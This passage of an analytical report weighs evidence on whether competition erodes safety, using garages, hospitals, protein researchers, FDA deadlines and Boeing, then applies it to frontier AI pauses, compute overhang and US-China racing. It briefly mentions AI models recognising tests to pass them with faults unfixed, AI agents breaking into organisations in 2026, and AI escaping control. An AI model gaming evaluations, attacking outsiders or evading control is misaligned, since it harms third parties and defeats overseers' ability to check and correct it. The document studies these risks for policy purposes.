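On average, 93% of cars passed. After allowing for mileage, age, model and neighbourhood, Bennett and colleagues found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, so roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates seemed to keep rising up to the sixth rival.

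Busy neighbourhoods differ from quiet ones in many ways, so a simple comparison of pass rates wouldn't show much. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which competition shouldn't matter:

- Some garages serve only their own fleet, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Luxury car owners were less likely to switch garages. For their cars, extra rivals made no significant difference.
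- The rules made it easier to fake a pass for cars built before the 2001 model year. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of these older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.

Newly opened garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. With no rivals nearby, however, they were slightly stricter.

The researchers caution that they haven't definitively shown cause and effect, since garages choose where to open. Still, it's hard to think of another explanation for all of these patterns. It's also encouraging that competition did little harm to the testing of newer cars, where the test was harder to fake.

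A garage that passes a polluting car in an emissions test pleases its customer but harms people who breathe the air. Something similar can happen whenever a firm chooses and pays its own inspector. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research which found that credit ratings rose when a third agency began competing to rate companies' bonds. If AI companies could choose among competing safety auditors, the most lenient auditor might get the most work.

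### Hospitals under two price rules

English hospitals have gone through two rounds of competition, with opposite results. In the first, during the 1990s, local health authorities and some family doctors bought treatment from public hospitals on patients' behalf. *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004) compared hospitals' death rates after heart attacks between 1995 and 1998 and found slightly higher rates where hospitals had more competition. The difference between hospitals with fairly few competitors and those with fairly many was only about a fifth of the death rate's usual variation.

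Propper and colleagues think this happened because buyers had tight budgets and knew what hospitals charged, but couldn't see hospitals' death rates, which the government didn't publish until 1999. Hospitals were supposed to charge no more than their average cost, but the rule was hard to enforce for individual departments. A hospital could therefore win contracts by charging less, while improving survival brought in little extra business.

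The study has only one average death rate per hospital, so it can't show how each hospital's death rate changed as competition increased. Areas with many hospitals also tend to be inner cities with poorer, sicker patients, and the researchers may not have fully allowed for this. The timing isn't ideal either. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) reports that the government actively promoted competition only until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it.

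In 2006 the government tried again with different rules. It gave every patient a choice of five hospitals and paid hospitals fixed prices (NBER, *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*), so they could no longer attract patients by being cheaper. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared how results changed after the reform in places where hospitals could easily compete and in places where they couldn't, using data on 162 hospitals with about 68,000 discharges each per year.

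Where competition was more feasible, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. This is stronger evidence than the earlier study because it compares changes over time, so lasting differences between cities and the countryside matter less. But the comparison is only valid if death rates in both kinds of place would have changed in the same way without the reform.

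Carol Propper worked on both studies, so the contrast probably doesn't reflect different researchers' prejudices. A small calculation shows how price rules could produce it. Suppose a hospital earns a margin m on each patient, and a safety measure costs k per patient. The measure pays for itself if it raises the number of patients by a share g, where

(m − k)(1 + g) > m, or g > k/(m − k).

With an assumed margin of £100 per patient, a hospital that spends £10 per patient on a safety measure needs 11% more patients to recover the cost. If rivals push prices down until the margin is £40, it needs 33% more. Price competition makes safety harder to afford, but it also makes buyers readier to switch to a better hospital. Fixed prices stop rivals from driving the margin down, so the patients gained from switching can cover more of the cost. If buyers can't tell which hospital is safer, the measure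 attracts no extra patients and never pays for itself.

### Firms that behave better under pressure

There is also broader evidence that competition can improve firms' conduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study in which firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety, had lower injury rates, and were more likely to tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals. Firms that broke the rules did worse in the market afterwards, but the effect was significant only for those under competitive pressure. This makes sense because customers who are angry with a monopolist can't switch to a competitor.

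These are correlations, and the researchers say only that such policies could plausibly reduce misconduct. Customers also can't punish misconduct they don't know about. An injured worker knows about the injury and can complain, but a driver whose car passed a fake test has good reason to keep quiet.

Thanassoulis (2022) offers a theoretical reason studies might disagree. In his model, a market with many small firms isn't vulnerable to misconduct if each firm responds to new rivals by serving its own niche, or if the dishonest choice provokes an emotional reaction. A mechanic who fakes an emissions test probably feels less troubled than one who knowingly returns a car with faulty brakes, even if the pollution does more harm in total. If so, that's a bad sign for AI, because skipping a week of tests is dull and abstract, and the people doing it can't picture a particular victim.

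### Scientists who fear being beaten

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the archive to study whether this rivalry lowers the quality of research. The archive suits this question because it includes objective measures of each structure's quality.

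In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who works longer on a project gets a better result but risks losing the race. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them most and do them worst. The data matched this prediction. Protein structures that looked more important beforehand attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

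Important proteins may be harder to study, which could explain the poor quality of work on them. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs put less emphasis on publishing first. If difficulty alone explained the pattern, these scientists' work on important proteins should have suffered just as much. It suffered less, which suggests that racing explains a good part of the pattern. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't as good as assigning scientists to race at random.

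*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, another paper by Hill and Stein (2025), found that the losers of such races received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. Even a loss of this size can make it sensible to hurry. Suppose another month of work would raise a paper's citations by 3%. If the chance that a rival publishes during that month is 10%, the expected loss is about 2%, so it's worth waiting. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is about 4%, and the scientist should publish now. If the loser lost 80% of the value, as might happen in a race for a technology that one company could dominate, a 5% chance would be enough to outweigh the 3% gain.

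Competition among protein-structure researchers is probably the closest parallel to frontier AI, because the competitors are researchers deciding when their work is good enough. It also suggests that AI developers would hurry most on the capabilities that matter most. But a poor protein structure can be improved later, and the damage is mostly wasted effort. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

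### Drugs approved at the last minute

A deadline can put people under pressure even without a rival. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and since the 1990s it has had target dates for its reviews. The rules that Congress revised in 1997 gave it ten months for a standard review and six for a priority drug. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

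In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied whether the FDA's review deadlines had made drugs less safe. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used the approval times of all new drug molecules the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to check whether drugs approved just before a deadline had more problems later.

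The original finding, as *News Briefs* reported it, was that drugs approved just before the deadline were up to five times as likely as the others to need a serious safety warning or leave the market. One drug approved just before the deadline was the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The comparison group included both drugs approved earlier and drugs that missed the deadline, so if the finding is right, the trouble came from rushing at the end and not just from short reviews.

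The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections but said the agency's records had errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. In the revised figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a later severe safety problem. That is only about 13 drugs, so correcting a few records could change the result a lot. Carpenter stands by his conclusion.

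Another explanation is that reviewers approve the easy drugs early and use all the available time on the doubtful ones. That could explain why the early approvals did better, but it doesn't explain as easily why the late ones did too. The researchers recommended relying more on extra staff and less on deadlines, which they thought would be safer and just as efficient (Psychiatric Times quotes the passage). In AI, this would work only for the parts of testing that can be divided among more people.

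### Boeing's answer to Airbus

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. In October 2018 one crashed in Indonesia 13 minutes after take-off, and less than five months later another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published its findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

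The committee's explanation gives prominence to Boeing's rivalry with Airbus, which had brought out the A320neo, a new version of its competing plane. Boeing was under what the report calls "tremendous financial pressure" to match it. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure as one of five main factors. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, said managers even put countdown clocks in conference rooms, signaling to employees that the schedule came before safety (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*).

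The remaining factors were faulty assumptions about the design, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own inspectors, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* recounts. So the FAA had the power to stop the plane but relied heavily on Boeing to tell it when that was necessary.

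Rivalry alone doesn't explain the crashes. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) quotes the committee's view that no single failure caused them, and Airbus faced the same competition. The staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and its account of Boeing's motives depends on their reading of the evidence. Rushed planes that turn out fine also don't get 18-month investigations, so this one case can't show how often rushing leads to crashes.

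The Boeing case shows that the market can punish a failure too late to prevent it. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars and led to the grounding of its best-selling plane, which its managers presumably didn't expect when they set the rushed schedule.

Aviation companies have been much more careful about AI. In a study summarised by Gupta (2020) in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Will Hunt found that they weren't in a race to the bottom and were using AI first in tasks that aren't critical to safety. The study predates the current generation of AI agents, but it shows that competing firms don't have to adopt a new technology everywhere at once.

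### What firms had to do to win

In these cases, competition mostly made firms better at whatever their customers rewarded. Whether that improved safety depended on who chose between the firms and what they could compare.

| Case | Who chose, and what they could compare | Who bore most of the harm | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines after 1978 | Passengers compared fares and reputations | Passengers and crew | No rise in accident risk |
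| New York garages | Drivers compared how readily garages passed cars | People breathing the air | More dirty cars passed |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Local buyers saw prices but not death rates | Patients | Slightly more deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients chose among hospitals with fixed prices | Patients | Fewer deaths |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Airlines compared prices and delivery dates | Passengers and crew | Two fatal crashes |

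In both England and New York, fixed prices stopped firms from competing on price, so they competed on quality as customers saw it. This helped patients in England, who wanted to survive, but not the people of New York, because the customers there were drivers who wanted a certificate. Regulated fares had a milder effect of this kind on American airlines before 1978, leading them to compete on service, as Rose notes in a review of the research. Fixing prices therefore helps only when customers want the safer product and can recognise it.

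Outside checks also mattered. New York's garages faced nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, and the state revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109. Those penalties reached fewer than 2% of the garages in the study, apparently too few to stop the fraud. The FAA and the FDA could keep a product off the market, but a regulator needs enough independence and time to use that power, and the FAA deferred to a manufacturer while the FDA was working to a deadline.

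### How frontier AI compares

AI customers can't tell whether a model would misbehave in circumstances they never see. Hospital buyers in the 1990s were in a similar position, because they knew hospitals' prices but little about their patients' chances of survival. Publishing comparable figures on incidents, as England eventually did with hospital deaths, could give careful companies an advantage, but the figures would have to be hard to fake. Even if its developer was honest, a model that recognises tests could pass one with its faults unfixed, as an older car can when somebody has just erased its fault codes.

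AI companies set their own prices, so a company that spends more on safety has to charge customers more or accept a lower profit. Suppose a company charges $100 for a service that uses $50 of computing power, and monitoring adds 20% to that cost, as OpenAI estimates. Monitoring would take $10 of the company's $50 margin, so by the hospital formula it would have to attract 25% more customers to pay for itself. If a rival forced the price down to $70, the margin before monitoring would be only $20, and monitoring would have to double the number of customers. The company also has other reasons to pay for monitoring, since it protects the company from its own agents.

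Fixing the price of AI wouldn't solve this problem. Companies would compete harder on capability, which customers can easily see, and might release new models even sooner. Price rules also wouldn't reduce the hope of reaching very advanced AI first, which is the part of the contest that worries people most.

Rose found that the airlines that became less safe when profits fell were mainly the smaller ones, which suggests that investors' money may offer some protection. The leading AI companies have raised enormous sums and can afford safety staff, so the greater danger could come from a struggling company behind them. However, the FAA also oversaw the large airlines, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without it.

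The harm from a badly aligned model would fall largely on outsiders, as it does in emissions testing. The organisations that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026 hadn't bought the models that attacked them. But AI companies have a stronger reason to be careful than garages do, because a global catastrophe would also harm their executives and their families, whereas a garage owner barely notices the extra pollution from one dirty car. In Gan's model, labs still race despite this.

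Airlines have another incentive to be safe that AI companies mostly lack. Rose points out that passengers, employees and insurers all have good reason to watch an airline's safety, and can penalise an unsafe one by paying less for tickets, demanding higher wages and charging more for insurance. Insurers can estimate next year's crashes from thousands of days of flying, but they have no comparable basis for pricing the chance that an AI system escapes control.

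AI also has a much weaker outside check than planes or drugs. The White House Accord is voluntary, so its auditors can't keep a model off the market as the FAA can keep a plane on the ground. Companies have sometimes withheld models on their own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A law could give a regulator the power to block a release, but the Boeing case suggests that this wouldn't help much if the regulator had to rely on the developer's staff to understand the product. Few people outside the frontier companies know enough to examine a frontier model, and the companies can pay them far more than a government can.

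### Where the comparison breaks down

A regulator that can block sales has a lot of control over planes and drugs, because most of the danger begins when the public uses them. An AI model can do damage before anyone buys it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A rule modelled on drug approval would have to cover training and internal use, much as regulators oversee drug trials before approval.

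The older industries also had time to learn. Rose's data cover 30 years of American airline flights, and each crash gave investigators evidence that could make later planes safer. Even so, the second Boeing 737 MAX crash came less than five months after the first, before anyone had fixed the problem. Frontier AI companies have less time to learn, because they release new models every few months.

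All the measured effects are for harms common enough to count. With about three accidents per million flights, a 7% change in the accident rate matters, and statisticians can detect it. No similar figure exists for a disaster that could happen only once. If competition raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.07%, nobody could tell the difference from experience, and even a doubling to 2% would probably go unnoticed for decades.

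The size of these effects doesn't carry over to AI, in either direction. Average effects in airlines, garages and hospitals were small, but the airlines and garages had safety rules throughout, and their products were much better understood than frontier models are. Nearly all the studies also compare more competition with somewhat less. They don't show what happens when a handful of companies believe that whoever comes first could win almost everything. The protein researchers came closest to that situation, but they were racing for citations.

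## Whether slowing down yields usable time

Even if racing makes AI more dangerous, slowing down might not make it safer. A delay helps only if dangerous systems arrive later and developers spend the extra time on alignment. Better chips can cancel part of the delay, a rival can use it to catch up, and the company that slowed down can spend the time on something else.

### The computing overhang

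When a lab pauses its training runs, factories keep making chips, the lab can keep installing them, and researchers elsewhere keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, the lab can use this backlog, called a computing overhang, all at once and move faster than before.

Gan's takeoff model gives an idea of how much delay an overhang could cancel. In the model, a lab's computing power doubles every six months, but research speed doubles only every twelve because of diminishing returns. Suppose a lab stops capability research for p months at the start and then returns to its usual 50% share of computing power. The takeoff, which would have taken 18 months, now takes T months after the pause, where

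2^((p + T)/12) = 2^(p/12) + 2^(18/12) − 1.

| Pause at the start | Takeoff after the pause | Delay left at the end | Research share that would repeat the original path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 17.1 months | 2 weeks | 43% |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 3.1% |

More than half of the delay from a one-year pause is lost by the time capability finishes rising. The faster finish may matter even more than the lost months. The second half of the rise, where Gan puts three quarters of the danger, takes about two months after the pause instead of three. This is a mild version of the jump that Belrose feared.

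But a lab doesn't have to use all the computing power it has. Gan shows that a lab starting τ months late can repeat its original path exactly if it gives capability research a share of

50% × 2^(−τ/6).

After a year, this gives the eighth in Gan's schedule, which puts safety research first. The lab reaches every level of capability exactly a year late, so the full delay lasts, and it can use the freed computing power for safety.

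But the lab must hold itself to an eighth when it could use half, which is hard with a rival close behind. A regulator could enforce the limit by checking how the lab uses its chips. Gan counts only computing power, however. If better methods also doubled what each chip could achieve during the year, the lab would have to cut its share to a sixteenth, and methods are harder to police than chip use.

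The overhang could also be smaller than it appears in the table, because investors would probably pay for fewer chips during a long pause. This drop in investment would also leave less money for safety research.

### How far behind China is

Current estimates of the American lead over China range from about four months to a year. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months, IFP estimates eight, and Amodei usually says six to twelve at most. These are judgments, and they don't directly show how long China would need to catch up if the Americans stopped.

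Catching up could take longer than the lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which economists call diffusion. As the gap closes, there is less left to learn. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it reaches a halted leader after

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

months. Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. If diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the lead. If diffusion supplies nothing, it takes exactly as long.

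Nobody has measured this share for China. Gan's main example uses 81%, which follows from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch up. If Chinese companies depend less on American work than that, they would close a six-month gap in less than a year.

### A pause with a clock

In this example, the leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but the time needed to close it shrinks. Available computing power keeps growing, so a programme that the follower starts in secret after two years has 16 times as much as one started on the first day.

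| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must be able to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

The last column comes from a game in which each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond. If inspectors catch it in time, it gets only 1. A 32% chance of getting caught is therefore enough to deter it, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The less time a secret programme needs, the harder inspectors must work to keep the chance at 32%. At the cost Gan assumes, the two countries will pay for inspections that find a programme in 18 months on average, but not for faster ones, so an agreement can hold until month 18.9.

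Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections as illustrations, so that date isn't a forecast. Halving the cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If the two countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the date moves to month 25.5. More evenly matched rivals have less time. On the first day, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement at the assumed cost.

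Being overtaken during a pause may not be a disaster. In Gan's example, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. The time until the follower overtakes the leader matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it militarily.

A bigger uncertainty is how much the pause improves safety. Gan finds that a 24-month mutual pause cuts the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the follower still has to complete its own takeoff, the two years of safety research barely help and the risk is 79%, because Gan assumes the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

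Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

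### What Anthropic wants six weeks for

Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training from November to January is a small test of how a company spends extra time. Amodei says the company wants to protect the next model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and improve the model's alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied by January. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic said in the share prospectus it filed in October that it needed the delay to guard against theft of its weights.

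Much of the other work Amodei describes is also about security. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. Even a perfectly aligned model can be stolen or misused, so time spent on these problems doesn't make a model more likely to do what its developers intend.

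Security can still give alignment research more time. A rival that steals a model's weights catches up at once, while one that copies less takes longer. In Gan's example, halving diffusion extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Six weeks of work on security could therefore protect more than six weeks of lead, but this would help alignment only if Anthropic later used the lead for alignment work.

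The six weeks allow for some kinds of alignment research but not others. Agents like those Chen and colleagues tested could run about twenty 48-hour searches in a row, but a two-month experiment wouldn't fit. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz would use slower development to make interpretability much better, give outside auditors a lot of practice, and automate alignment research. These sound like projects that would take years rather than weeks.

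Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic has slowed down. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wonders whether the company had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent this time on their later training anyway. Another replies that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. That seems reasonable to expect if the pause were completely fabricated, but less so if it were real and just delayed Anthropic less than it appeared to. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers saw little sign of a slowdown.

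After the summer's pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that companies needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing". Anthropic could answer him by publishing what it had tried to fix by January and what it had managed to fix.

### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic's capability researchers must now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on later ones. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency increase that substantially.

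Häggström calculates that if there are six more generations before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, a 14-day wait for each will add 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the legal wait would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September.

Both figures are too high, as Häggström points out for his own. They assume that research stops during the wait, but the company carries on with its older models. Suppose a new model makes research 25% faster than its predecessor. Waiting 14 days to use it would then delay research by less than three days, and six such waits would delay it by about 17 days. Six waits of 90 days would delay it by about three and a half months. The delays would be longer if each model made research much faster than the last one did.

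These totals understate how much the wait helps safety, because only capability research has to wait. Alignment researchers can use the new model from the first day, two weeks before capability teams can. But Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety, and plenty of work could count as either safety or capability research. For example, research that makes a model better at following long instructions might make it both more obedient and more capable.

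A wait that binds only American companies could raise the total risk. Gan models a similar rule, under which the leader's researchers must use an AI that is some months old. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but with a follower racing, it raises the global risk from 80% to 87%. It slows the leader most near the end, when AIs are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. The AI Futures Project's example of such a rule uses a lag of nine months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would probably have a smaller effect on both risks.

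### What rivals did

Anthropic's main competitors haven't adopted its timetable. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay was published, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

OpenAI prefers the limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed in its *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours of Amodei's essay. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with proof that people can still monitor their models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

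OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki himself admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Its proposal relies on an agreement among labs, whereas Amodei wants a law.

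Until there is either, Anthropic has to weigh the safety it gains from a delay against the greater risk of being overtaken. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with rough estimates of an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if a rival does. If a delay cut Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 40%, it would have to raise the 80% to 85% just to keep the overall chance of a good outcome at 70%. A six-week delay would probably reduce Anthropic's chance of being first by much less than ten points, so it wouldn't have to improve safety as much. If Anthropic halted for several years while rivals carried on, a rival would get there first, and Anthropic's alignment research would help only if the rivals used it.
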